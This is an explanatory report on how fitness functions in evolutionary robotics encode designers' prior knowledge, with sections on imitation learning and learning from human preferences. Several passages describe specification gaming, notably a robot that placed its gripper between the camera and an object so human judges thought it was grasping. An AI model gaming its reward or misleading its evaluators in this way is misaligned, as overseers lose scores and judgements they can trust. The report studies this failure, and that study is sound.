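# Prior knowledge in fitness functions: what evolved controllers learn and how they game the score

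## How controllers are evolved, and how much the score tells them

In evolutionary robotics, researchers evolve a robot's control system instead of programming it by hand. They start with a population of random controllers, let each one drive the robot for a short time, score what happens, and copy the high scorers with small random changes. After dozens or hundreds of rounds, the population may contain a controller that does the job well. The idea dates from the end of the 1980s, and researchers published the first simulated robots of this kind a couple of years later, as Floreano and Mondada describe in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*.

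A controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The fitness function is the rule that scores each controller, and the computer uses these scores to choose which controllers to copy.

Much of the method's appeal is that the designer need not know the solution in advance. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008), a survey of work on real robots, describes designers who know what task they want a robot to perform but not how the robot will perform it. But someone still has to choose what the fitness function measures, and that choice usually reflects a belief about how the robot ought to succeed. Prior knowledge ("a priori knowledge" in the literature) is whatever the designer already believes about how to solve the task that has gone into the score.

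Fitness functions vary widely in how much prior knowledge they contain. A designer can write down the right motor command for every situation and score controllers for matching it, or can record only whether the robot succeeded. Most published fitness functions lie between these extremes. The amount of prior knowledge affects how much a controller learns that its designer did not already know, and how a poor controller can score well.

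### The evolutionary loop on a small robot

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole process on a physical robot when nearly everyone else worked in simulation. The robot, a Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across that weighs 70 grams. It has two motorised wheels that can each turn in either direction, and eight infrared sensors that respond more strongly to closer objects. Six sensors are on one side of the body and two are on the other. The robot had to move around a looping corridor without hitting the walls. The corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide, inside a box of about 80 by 50 cm.

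A small neural network connected the sensors to the wheels. Each of its two output units set the speed of one wheel and received signals from all eight sensors, the other output unit and its own previous state. The network therefore had 20 connection strengths, or weights, and two thresholds, one for each output unit. Only these 22 numbers evolved; the layout of the network stayed fixed.

1. The computer filled a population with 80 strings of small random numbers, each string describing one network.
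2. It loaded a string into the network and let the robot run for 80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds, about 24 seconds in all. A timed run of this kind, from which the computer works out a score, is a trial.
3. During the trial it computed the fitness function at every action.
4. It then drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds, so that the next controller would not simply inherit the spot where the last one had stopped, and went on to the next string.
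5. After all 80 trials it chose parents by a lottery in which a higher score bought a better chance. It occasionally spliced two parents' strings together (crossover), and it shifted some of the numbers by a random amount of up to 0.5 (mutation). The offspring formed the next generation.

A generation took about 39 minutes, so a run of 100 generations lasted some 65 hours. The score at each action was

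Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds once direction counts, and i is the reading of the most strongly activated sensor. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The factors therefore favour fast wheels, straight motion and distance from walls. Because they multiply, a controller cannot buy its way out of a failure on one of them: a robot that spins on the spot at full speed has the largest possible Δv and scores zero, as does one that stands still. The square root makes the straightness factor harsh on small deviations. A Δv of only 0.04 already costs a fifth of the score.

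In the early generations, the best controllers crept forward at about 2 mm per second, and whether they crashed depended largely on where they started. Most of the others rotated in place. By about the 50th generation, the best ones ran smooth laps of the corridor. They also did two things that were not specified in the formula. They drove with the six-sensor side in front, since controllers that went the other way got stuck in corners they could not detect, and they settled at a top speed of 48 mm per second, although the motors allowed 80. Sensor readings arrived only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would often have hit a wall before detecting it.

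The rest of the field uses the same cycle, which Doncieux and colleagues (2015) describe as the standard scheme in *Evolutionary robotics*. Neural networks are the usual choice of controller because they take raw sensor readings and output low-level motor commands, which suits a method meant to rely on as little prior knowledge as possible. But Nelson and colleagues counted neural networks in only about 40% of the work, and evolvable programs in about 30%.

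Selection acts on differences between scores, so designers are constantly tempted to put more into the fitness function. Togelius (2003), in *Evolution of the layers in a subsumption architecture robot controller*, gives the example of a robot that should drive in a circle. If a perfect circle scores one and everything else scores zero, the behaviour will almost certainly never evolve. The population can improve gradually if a curved path scores more than a straight one, and a rounder path more still. The extreme case is the bootstrap problem, in which every controller in the first population gets the same score, usually zero, and evolution cannot start. The obvious remedy is to give higher scores to attempts that come closer to success, but the designer must then already have a view on which failures those are.

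### Behavioural and aggregate terms

A robot might have to reach a lamp, a task called phototaxis. The designer could give it one point for arriving. This is an aggregate term, which measures what the robot achieved, regardless of how. Or the designer could score the robot on the share of the trial it spends pointing towards the lamp. This is a behavioural term, which measures how the robot acts.

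Nelson and colleagues, from whom the example comes, classify a whole fitness function by the terms it contains. An aggregate fitness function scores only final success or the final quantity achieved, for example, whether the robot reached the lamp. A behavioural fitness function contains only behavioural terms, such as pointing at the lamp. A tailored fitness function, such as one that combines arrival and pointing, is made by hand and gives credit for partial or full completion of the task, often with behavioural terms added. A training-data fitness function needs neither kind of term. The designer would record the correct wheel speeds for many sensor readings, perhaps by steering the robot to the lamp by hand, and score each controller on how closely it reproduces them.

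Partial credit is hard to classify. Suppose the score rises as the robot gets nearer to the lamp. This seems to reward only achievement, not a particular method, and Nelson and colleagues count it as an aggregate term, but they point out that it carries the information that being closer is better. That is true in an open room. In a building full of corridors, the only way to the lamp may begin by leading away from it, and then a controller that sets off correctly scores worse than one that drives up against the nearest wall. When following rising scores leads away from the real solution, the situation is called deception.

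All of these scores are measurable proxies for what the designer wants. Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that would explore while avoiding obstacles, but they measured wheel speed, straightness and sensor activity. A robot that laps one corridor forever does as well on those measures as one that keeps finding new ground. Matteini (2018) notes in a footnote in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* that the fitness function never defines the task entirely, so a better score does not imply better performance.

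Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while failing its intended purpose. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, people more often call this reward hacking. Reward misspecification is the underlying mismatch between the reward as written and what the designer wants, and it exists whether or not any system exploits it.

### Seven classes, ordered by prior knowledge

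Nelson and colleagues sort the fitness functions of the field into seven classes and give each a level of prior knowledge.

| Class | What the score depends on | Level according to Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Match with recorded correct outputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | How the robot acts | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, then harder ones as the designer changes the function | Moderate to high |
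| Tailored | Partial or full completion, often with behavioural terms | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Performance in surroundings that the designer makes steadily harder | Moderate |
| Competitive and co-competitive | Performance against other evolving robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Final success or final quantity | Very low |

In functional incremental evolution, the designer changes the fitness function as evolution proceeds, and so has to decide which sub-skills the solution needs and in what order. This sets the path of the search as well as its goal. In environmental incremental evolution, the designer keeps the fitness function fixed and makes the environment harder, for example by adding obstacles or distance. Competition can make the task harder without any intervention, because prey face a harder test as the predators improve, even though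 the fitness function is unchanged. Most work in the field uses behavioural or tailored fitness functions, which researchers develop by trial and error.

Nelson and colleagues rank fitness functions by how much prior knowledge they contain, rather than by speed or the quality of the finished controller, because this ranking reflects "the level of truly novel learning that has been accomplished". If the score already rewards a robot for turning when its front sensors light up, a robot that turns has learned little that the designer did not know. On this view, evolving lamp-seeking controllers with much less prior knowledge would be a real advance, but evolving them in half the computing time would not. A practical reason is that success alone cannot distinguish methods, because failed attempts mostly go unpublished and almost every paper reports success.

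The argument is sound within its limits, but a low level of prior knowledge in the fitness function does not guarantee that a controller learns much. With an aggregate score for "move forward", a wheeled robot on an open floor only has to switch its motors on, while a legged robot has to coordinate 12 to 20 joints. The level of knowledge therefore helps us judge learning only if we also consider the difficulty of the task. Nelson and colleagues do judge research by both, but they have no scale for difficulty.

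### Fitness Space

Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* describes an older scheme, the "Fitness Space", which splits prior knowledge along three axes. The paper explains the scheme using the problem of making a legged robot walk.

The functional–behavioural axis runs from scores that measure causes to scores that measure effects. A functional score measures how the system works internally. One early experiment on a walking robot scored the frequency and amplitude of the controller's oscillations, which assumes that the researchers knew which oscillations make a robot walk. A behavioural score measures the effect, such as the distance the robot covers in a given time. If a wheel wears down and the robot starts veering to one side, a purely functional score will not reflect the fault, whereas selection on a behavioural score will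 tend to favour controllers that compensate for it. But a behavioural score may also produce a robot that crawls when the designer hoped for one that walks.

The external–internal axis describes whether the robot itself can measure the variables used in the score. Battery charge is internal because the robot has access to it. The exact distance between robot and obstacle is external, and measuring it on a physical robot requires an overhead camera or some other positioning device. In simulation every variable is equally easy to read, so designers who start there tend to use external scores and then find that they cannot continue evolution on the real robot.

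The explicit–implicit axis reflects how many constraints a person imposes on selection. Floreano and Urzelai use the number of components in the fitness formula as a rough indicator. A score with separate components for food gathered, distance from predators and recognition of one's own kind is explicit. Simulated ecosystems in which a creature reproduces whenever its energy passes a threshold are at the implicit end, because they have little or no formula.

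One corner of the space (functional, external, explicit) corresponds to conventional engineering optimisation, and the opposite corner (behavioural, internal, implicit) to what the two researchers call autonomous self-organisation. They say they prefer the second corner. In their view, a robot evolved under many explicit constraints can hardly show unexpected abilities.

Fitness Space and the 2008 survey by Nelson and colleagues use "behavioural" in nearly opposite senses. In Fitness Space, the word refers to the effects of what a robot does. In the survey, it refers to how the robot acts, and "aggregate" is the term for results. In Floreano and Urzelai's own experiment, a Khepera robot had to drive over a patch of floor that switched on a lamp at the other end of the arena, then go and stay under the lamp. Its score was the number of time steps it spent under the lit lamp, divided by the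 500 steps of the trial. Nothing rewarded finding the switch, driving straight or following the light. Floreano and Urzelai call this score completely behavioural. Under the survey's definitions it is much closer to aggregate, because it counts time in the right place and ignores how the robot got there. From here on, this report uses "behavioural" as Nelson and colleagues do, to describe how the robot acts.

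### How far prior knowledge can be measured

Both schemes can rank fitness functions, but neither can measure how much prior knowledge they contain. Floreano and Urzelai say that Fitness Space supports only categories and rank orders. They compare it to scratching two minerals together, which shows which one is softer but not by how much. Nelson and colleagues likewise call their chart of classes and knowledge levels qualitative. Under either scheme, it would be meaningless to claim that one fitness function contains half the prior knowledge of another, and there is no reason to think that the step from "very high" to "high" equals the step from "moderate" to "very low".

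Even the ordering is incomplete. Tailored and environmental incremental functions share the level "moderate", and the competitive class spans several levels. Using three axes adds another difficulty, because each of two functions can rank higher on a different axis. Floreano and Urzelai compare two hypothetical scores for a walking robot. The first combines prescribed leg oscillations, distance covered and the reading of a sensor under the belly. The second combines the current sent to the motors with the belly sensor reading. The first is more functional, more external and more explicit, so all three axes give the same order. Distance alone is harder to compare with the second score. It has a single component, which makes it more implicit, but it needs an outside observer, which makes it more external. The scheme gives no rule for weighing one difference against the other.

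The number of components in a fitness function is also a weak guide to how much prior knowledge the designer has put in. A single term that compares a robot's leg movements with a recorded gait specifies nearly everything about how the robot walks, while two loose terms may specify very little.

The class of a fitness function also depends on how the task is defined. Suppose the score is the distance a robot travels in a minute. If the task is to move, the score measures the achievement itself, so the function is aggregate. If the task is to reach a goal, the same score measures how the robot goes about it, and using it assumes that robots that keep moving are more likely to arrive. The amount of prior knowledge in a fitness function therefore depends on the task as well as the formula, and a designer can make a function appear to contain less of it by describing a less ambitious task. This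 most affects comparisons across papers, because each paper describes its task in its own words.

Prior knowledge also enters by routes other than the fitness function. Nelson and colleagues list some of these, such as the choice of sensors and motors, the design of the training environment, and the initial conditions. They set them aside because they consider the fitness function to hold the most explicit and varied knowledge about solutions, and because the robots in their survey are similar anyway, with more than half being wheeled and steering by running the two sides at different speeds. That decision is reasonable for a survey of fitness functions, but it leaves out effects that can be very large.

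The clearest case is Floreano and Mondada's second Khepera experiment. They kept the fitness function from the corridor run but dropped the straightness factor, and they moved the robot to a square arena with a battery charger in one corner and a lamp above it. A full battery lasted 50 time steps, but a robot that recharged could run for up to 150 and keep collecting score. No term in the score rewarded recharging. After about 200 generations, the best controllers toured the arena, avoided the walls, and timed their return to reach the charger with two or three steps of energy left. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada attribute the result to lifting constraints they had imposed on the earlier experiment.

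The score contained no instructions about recharging, but Floreano and Mondada built guidance towards it into the rest of the set-up. They fitted the robot with light sensors, a floor sensor and a battery gauge, gave the network five extra units, and made the lamp over the charger the only light in the room. When they later moved the lamp to another corner and left the charger in place, the robot drove to the lamp and stayed near it until its battery ran out. It had learned, in good part, to use a cue that its designers had provided. Floreano and Mondada attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the environment, in which they include the robot's body and sensors. But the arena, sensors, network and formula all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

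The form of the controller also matters, and the evidence here is clearer because the fitness function stayed the same. In the lamp-switching task, Floreano and Urzelai evolved networks under several genetic encodings, or ways of writing a network as a string. With one gene for each connection and weights that stayed constant during the trial, the best controllers reached a fitness of about 0.5. A more compact encoding, with one gene per unit, forced all the connections entering a unit to have the same strength, and fitness was zero in every generation. The same compact encoding reached about 0.6 when the genes instead specified rules for changing the connections during the trial. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

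The rules for ending a trial can also contain prior knowledge. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2003) kept the corridor score's factors for speed and straightness but dropped its factor for distance from walls. Instead, the trial ended as soon as the robot hit an obstacle, which cut off any further score. The new function has fewer components, and by that count less prior knowledge, but the requirement to avoid obstacles has only moved from the formula into the rules of the trial. The requirement is also looser, because a robot may now pass at any distance from a wall as long as it does not touch it.

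Godzik and colleagues also discuss a case in which knowledge seems to have moved the other way, from the controller into the score. In 1994 Yamauchi and Beer tried to evolve a simulated robot that could learn during its lifetime. The robot had to approach a light in some conditions and move away from it in others, using its first trial to find out which condition held and acting on that afterwards. Tuci, Harvey and Quinn (2002) report in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks* that Yamauchi and Beer failed to evolve a single network for this task. They instead evolved separate modules, which they had partitioned by hand, and gave the robot a hard-wired signal that indicated when it had done well. Tuci and colleagues later succeeded with one undivided network and no such signal.

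Godzik and colleagues attribute their success to a complete black-box approach, in which the designer leaves everything but the fitness function to evolution. But the fitness function needed careful design. The reward lay under the light only half of the time, yet the score had to give more credit for approaching the light than for fleeing it. Under equal credit, a controller that always approaches and one that always flees would earn the same on average, so selection would not favor either. The extra credit broke the tie and, in effect, led the population to learn the approaching half of the task first.

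This reading helped Godzik and colleagues argue for their own proposal, a compromise in which evolution assembles ready-made behaviours, because it implied that the black-box approach was not really a black box. The observation does not depend on their proposal, though. Togelius, who was arguing for a different method, came to much the same view of the learning experiments of the period, including those of Tuci and colleagues. He writes that even for something as simple as learning whether to go left or right, researchers usually had to tweak parameters and ingeniously redesign the fitness function. The published formula does not show this redesign, so classifying the formula cannot detect all the prior knowledge involved. A one-line score that works may be the tenth its author tried, and what the author learned from the other nine is also prior knowledge on any sensible definition.

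The rankings are still useful, but only for comparing experiments in which little else varies. Floreano and Urzelai require the sensors, environment, task, controller and genetic encoding to stay constant in comparisons that use their own scheme. Few pairs of published experiments come close to meeting this condition. Wales, Wells and Meeden, who use a simpler three-level scheme, are among the few researchers to have varied the prior knowledge in the score while keeping the task the same.

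## Scoring against recorded examples: training-data fitness functions

Training-data fitness functions, which score a controller on how closely it reproduces recorded motor commands, contain the most prior knowledge of the seven classes. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

E = (1/n) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of recorded steps, yᵢ is the recorded command at step i, and ŷᵢ is the command that the controller gives for the same sensor readings. Evolution favours high scores, so the fitness is −E or some other quantity that rises as the error falls.

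The main use in robotics is copying a human or other trainer, which Nelson and colleagues call mimetic learning. With a human driver, it goes as follows:

1. A person drives the robot by remote control while the computer stores the sensor readings and the person's command at every step.
2. The computer fills a population with random controllers.
3. It feeds the stored readings to each controller and notes the commands that the controller would have given.
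4. It computes E for each controller, copies those with the lowest error, and makes small random changes.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.
6. The best controller drives the robot for the first time.

The robot stands still from step 2 to step 5. In the other classes, a controller is scored in a trial where its actions affect what happens to it next. Here, its mistakes don't affect the robot until evolution is over.

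Ordinary neural-network training uses the same kind of error measure, and the experiments below used it or similar methods, rather than evolution, to fit their controllers. The results are still relevant to evolved controllers because the failures come from the score and the data, not the search.

### Why the level is "very high"

Nelson and colleagues argue that a data set is sufficient only if a learner can infer from it a rule that holds in new situations. An ideal set therefore contains every important feature of the solution, at least implicitly. For complex tasks such data are usually unavailable, and anyone who knew enough to create them could use that knowledge to build a more traditional controller. Matteini concludes that a robot trained this way will not discover anything new.

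The point about traditional controllers is too strong. People can drive a car or fold a shirt without being able to write down the rules, so a recording can capture skill that nobody has managed to program. But the rating still seems right, since the driver supplied the solution either way.

### A controller that never turns

Suppose a person drives a robot along a corridor with five corners, and the computer records 1,000 steps. On 950 of them the steering command is 0 (straight ahead). On the other 50, ten for each corner, it is 1 (full right). A controller that outputs 0 whatever its sensors read is exactly right 950 times and wrong by 1 fifty times:

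E = (950 × 0² + 50 × 1²) / 1,000 = 0.05

Steering at random between −1 and 1 would give an error of about 0.38, so this controller would look excellent in an early generation, even though it hits the wall at the first corner. A second controller turns at every corner but wobbles, with a command always 0.25 away from the recorded one, so its error is 0.25², or 0.0625. If the corridor is wide enough for the wobble, the second controller completes the course but still scores worse than the one that crashes.

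The designer could give the corner steps more weight. If they counted for half the total, the never-turning controller's error would rise to 0.5, while the other controller's would stay at 0.0625. But the designer would have to know beforehand that corners matter, which adds more prior knowledge to the score.

Real recordings can be lopsided too. About 75% of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives used for testing driving software, is simple straight driving, according to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025). In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that received data such as the car's past path and speed but no camera images or laser scans, so it could not detect pedestrians. It still predicted the recorded paths about as well as planners that had such sensor data, and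 cut the average error by about 20%.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that even planners with cameras tend to rely mainly on the car's own speed and state when they receive that data too. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* reports that the error of one such planner, VAD, rose by more than 800% when the speed reading was zero.

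### Small errors that carry the robot off course

A controller can match the recordings closely at corners and on straights and still fail when it drives on its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains this with an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell.

Suppose a controller errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher met. If errors had no after-effects, a run of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But one error may take the robot somewhere the teacher never went, where the controller has no examples to go by and may be wrong at every remaining step. Such an error can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a run of 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. This is a worst case,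 but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

The damage grows only in proportion to T if ε is the error rate in the situations that the controller itself gets into, and if a competent driver could recover quickly from any single mistake. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to meet the first condition. The teacher drives first, and the computer fits a controller to the recording. Then the controller drives, and the teacher supplies the correct command for each situation it reaches. The computer adds these situations and commands to the data, fits a new controller to the whole collection, and repeats the cycle.

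One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A simple linear controller turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 steps per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after fifteen.

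In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Controllers that learned only from its play often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position they had no examples of.

DAgger works by reintroducing trials, so that the controller's own driving helps determine which situations are scored. It also requires more of the teacher, who has to know what to do in positions a good driver would never get into.

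Drift of this kind still affects the large robot models of 2026, many of which learn from recorded demonstrations. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started simulated robots in states that earlier mistakes had produced, such as a lost grip or a displaced object. On one platform, the model UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of runs from the normal start but only 48.00% from these states. Of the six models, π0.5 did best from these states, at 64.40%, although it did slightly worse than UnifoLM from the normal start.

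The benchmark includes only states from which reference models recovered in 10% to 90% of attempts, so these rates don't measure recovery in ordinary use. On the other platform, models recovered from only 15% to 20% of the states taken from their own failed runs, but other models recovered from 58% to 70% of the states in the same groups, so recovery was often possible.

Researchers still use DAgger's remedy. *InfraVLA* (2026) concerns robots that navigate with the help of fixed cameras. After a robot leaves the demonstrated path, a supervisor takes over, and the drive back becomes training data.

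### Copying a correlate instead of the cause

Suppose the controller in the corridor example also receives the command from the previous step as an input. The human's command changes only at the start and end of each corner, ten times in 1,000 steps, so a controller that always repeats the human's previous command has an error of 10/1,000, or 0.01. This is a fifth of the error of the controller that never turns. When it drives alone, however, it repeats its own previous command, so it starts out straight and keeps going straight until it hits the wall.

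*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a controller responds to something that accompanies the expert's action rather than to what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A controller that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well but is useless on the road. If the designer covers the dashboard, the controller has to learn from what is in front of the car.

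They tested the idea on several tasks, including the video game Pong. Two controllers learned from the same demonstrations, but one of them saw the previous action printed on the screen. That controller had lower error on demonstrations held back from training but scored lower when it played. Testing on held-back data, the standard check on a learned model, does not reveal this problem because the correlation between the previous action and the next one is just as strong in the held-back recordings.

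De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in a realistic video game. Controllers that received the car's recent path predicted held-out commands better than controllers that didn't. But when they drove the car, they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread).

De Haan and colleagues solve this by training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then look for the right subset by running the candidates, or by asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagree. Like DAgger, this method needs information that the original recordings do not contain.

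Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate failure from drift. De Haan and colleagues think that it often underlies drift. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention earlier work that denied this and blamed drift alone. They consider the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", whatever it is called.

Recent results support them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They made the object named in the instruction trade places with another object. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the named object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

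π0.5's internal links between the object's name and the image followed the object to its new place, so an inability to see the object does not fully explain the failure. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route by which the instruction affects the motor commands without passing through the image, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 out of 200 by a stricter count. In the original scenes, the model with the blocked route still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. When every object stays where it was in the demonstrations, remembering its place works as well as looking for it, so a score based on those demonstrations does little to favor looking.

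A larger data set does not necessarily help. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, has over a million episodes, but *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that it consists of separate sets with little variety inside each and little overlap between them. The researchers also trained a model on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. Given the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the model carried out the first instruction.

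Guo and colleagues let a human operator take over when π0.5 went wrong, and used the takeovers to train a small module that adjusts the model's commands. Two hours of human data raised the success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The module could have suffered from causal confusion, so they did not give it the model's own command as an input.

### Letting a person judge

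Imitation needs someone who can demonstrate the task. In breeder or clicker training, a person watches each behaviour and scores it. Nelson and colleagues discuss this alongside training-data functions because each session in effect creates a new set of examples marked good or bad. The trainer still relies on prior knowledge of how to do the task, but does not have to write a fitness function.

The method takes a lot of the trainer's time. A person scoring every trial in 100 generations of Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment would have to watch for more than 53 hours.

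Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cut this cost by training a second network to predict the person's judgements and using its output as the reward. The person sees two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one. The network gives every step a predicted reward, and the computer assumes that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

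where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If clip 1 is ahead by one point, the person should prefer it about 73% of the time. The computer adjusts the network to fit the person's actual choices. Meanwhile the controller learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The method requires less knowledge than imitation does, because a person can recognise a backflip without being able to demonstrate one with the robot's body.

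Prior knowledge still enters through the instructions to the judges. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which one walking robot stood upright, and the robot learned better from their judgments than from simulated judges that applied the true reward exactly. Rules for ending a trial can also supply knowledge, and Godzik and colleagues used them to require obstacle avoidance. Christiano and colleagues removed the rules that ended a trial when the robot fell over, because these would have revealed part of the task.

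When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward, because the controller later moved on to behaviour that nobody had judged. In Pong, the controller sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to rallies that repeated endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces the problem, much as DAgger does for imitation, although a controller can still over-optimise a learned reward.

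Fresh comparisons don't help if the person misjudges the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The false grasp could therefore win comparisons, and training reinforced whatever won. This could happen without the controller having any model of the judges. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

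## Scoring how the robot acts: behavioural fitness functions

A designer who uses a behavioural fitness function only needs to describe what good driving looks like, for example fast wheels and low sensor readings. Evolution then finds the commands that produce it, so the designer does not need to know the right command for every situation.

Behavioural terms vary in how much they prescribe. For a robot that should move around without hitting anything, a strict term gives credit when the robot turns while its front sensors detect something close. A looser term gives credit when a command to drive forward moves the robot forward, which can't happen if the robot is stuck against a wall. This term leaves open how the robot stays clear of walls.

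The strict term can also reward the wrong behaviour. A robot that always keeps its distance from walls never triggers its front sensors, so it never earns credit for turning. If credit adds up over the trial, a robot that keeps driving up to walls and turning away scores better than one that stays clear of them.

### The corridor score, factor by factor

Nelson and colleagues write the score from Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment as

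f = mean(vl, vr) × (1 − √|vl − vr|) × (1 − s)

where vl and vr are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest infrared reading, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each factor rules out a shortcut that the other two would allow: parking away from the walls, spinning on the spot, or driving into a wall and keeping the wheels turning. The last would otherwise score well because the speed factor measures wheel speed rather than the distance the robot travels.

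This works only if the straightness factor takes account of the direction in which each wheel turns. It does in the original, although the short formula does not make this clear. If Floreano and Mondada had ignored direction, a robot spinning in open space with its wheels at full speed in opposite directions would have had a speed difference of zero and a perfect score.

The speed factor ignores direction, so the robot can earn the same maximum driving forwards or backwards. Evolution still produced a preference for driving with the six-sensor side in front, which a signed speed factor would have built in.

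The scale of the network's outputs also matters. They run from 0 (full speed one way) to 1 (full speed the other way), and 0.5 means stop. Putting them straight into the short formula would give a motionless robot in open space a score of 0.5 and a robot reversing at full speed a score of zero.

Even in its original form, the score does not completely rule out spinning. A robot that spins at full speed scores zero, but one that spins at four-ninths of full speed has a speed factor of 0.44 and a straightness factor of 0.33. With nothing in sensor range, it scores about 0.15, half of the highest score that Floreano and Mondada recorded in the corridor, 0.3.

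Other researchers changed the straightness factor. According to Nelson and colleagues, Lund and Miglino squared the speed difference instead of taking its square root, and Matellán and others used the plain difference. For wheel speeds of 1 and 0.96, the factor is 0.80 with the square root, 0.96 with the plain difference and 0.998 with the square. All three groups reported robots that drove around without hitting obstacles, so the exact penalty was probably not critical in their environments.

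Whether the designer multiplies or adds the terms can matter more. Banzhaf and others evolved obstacle avoidance on a Khepera by minimising

s − (vl + vr − |vl − vr|)

where s is the sum of all the infrared readings. For a robot driving forwards, the part in brackets is twice the speed of the slower wheel. High speed can therefore make up for high sensor readings, and whether it pays to press against a wall depends on how the designer scales speeds and readings against each other. In a product, a reading of 1 brings the score to zero at any speed.

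### Circling, and what the corridor adds

Consider a robot on an open floor with its left wheel at full speed and its right wheel at 0.96. Nothing is in sensor range, so

f = 0.98 × (1 − √0.04) × 1 = 0.78

Another robot drives straight down a corridor at 0.8 of full speed, with a strongest sensor reading of 0.3:

f = 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.56

The circling robot wins, although it never gets anywhere new. Its score rises to 0.84 under the original scaling, because full speeds in opposite directions are only 1 apart, so a difference of 0.04 counts as 0.02.

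If the wheels are about 5 cm apart, this circle has a radius of about 1.2 metres, too wide for the box that held the corridor. But a tight circle scores well too. With the right wheel at 0.6, the radius is about 10 cm and the score on the original scale is 0.44. In an empty arena of 40 by 45 cm, the robot could circle like this without coming within 5 cm of a wall, roughly the range of its sensors, and would score well above the 0.3 that the best controllers achieved in the corridor.

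The circle was impossible in the corridor because the passages were at most about twice as wide as the robot. Only a controller that followed the corridor could combine speed with a straight path. It took both the formula and the corridor to specify laps, so a designer who reused the formula in an open room might get a robot that circles.

The battery-charger experiment took place in an open arena, without the straightness factor. Floreano and Mondada point out that a robot could do reasonably well there by spinning far from the walls. The battery limited this strategy, partly replacing the straightness factor used in the corridor. A full charge lasted only a third of the longest possible trial, and the computer divided every total by that maximum length, so even a perfect spinner that never recharged could score no more than 0.33. Floreano and Mondada estimated that a robot that kept recharging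 could reach 0.7.

### What was left to learn

The corridor score prescribed how the robot should drive, but not how the network should produce that driving. Floreano and Mondada compared their evolved controllers with a hand-designed Braitenberg vehicle, in which an active sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite wheel. This design works well until matching sensors on the left and right are equally active. Then the drive to both motors falls towards zero and the robot gets stuck.

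The evolved controllers had a similar pattern of connections, but the best ones also used the links that carry the previous motor state into the next decision. The same sensor readings could therefore lead to different actions, and these controllers never got stuck in this way. They also avoided objects of other shapes, colours and textures, worked in full sunlight, and ran on other Kheperas with slightly different sensors. Floreano and Mondada repeated the evolution many times and got reliable results.

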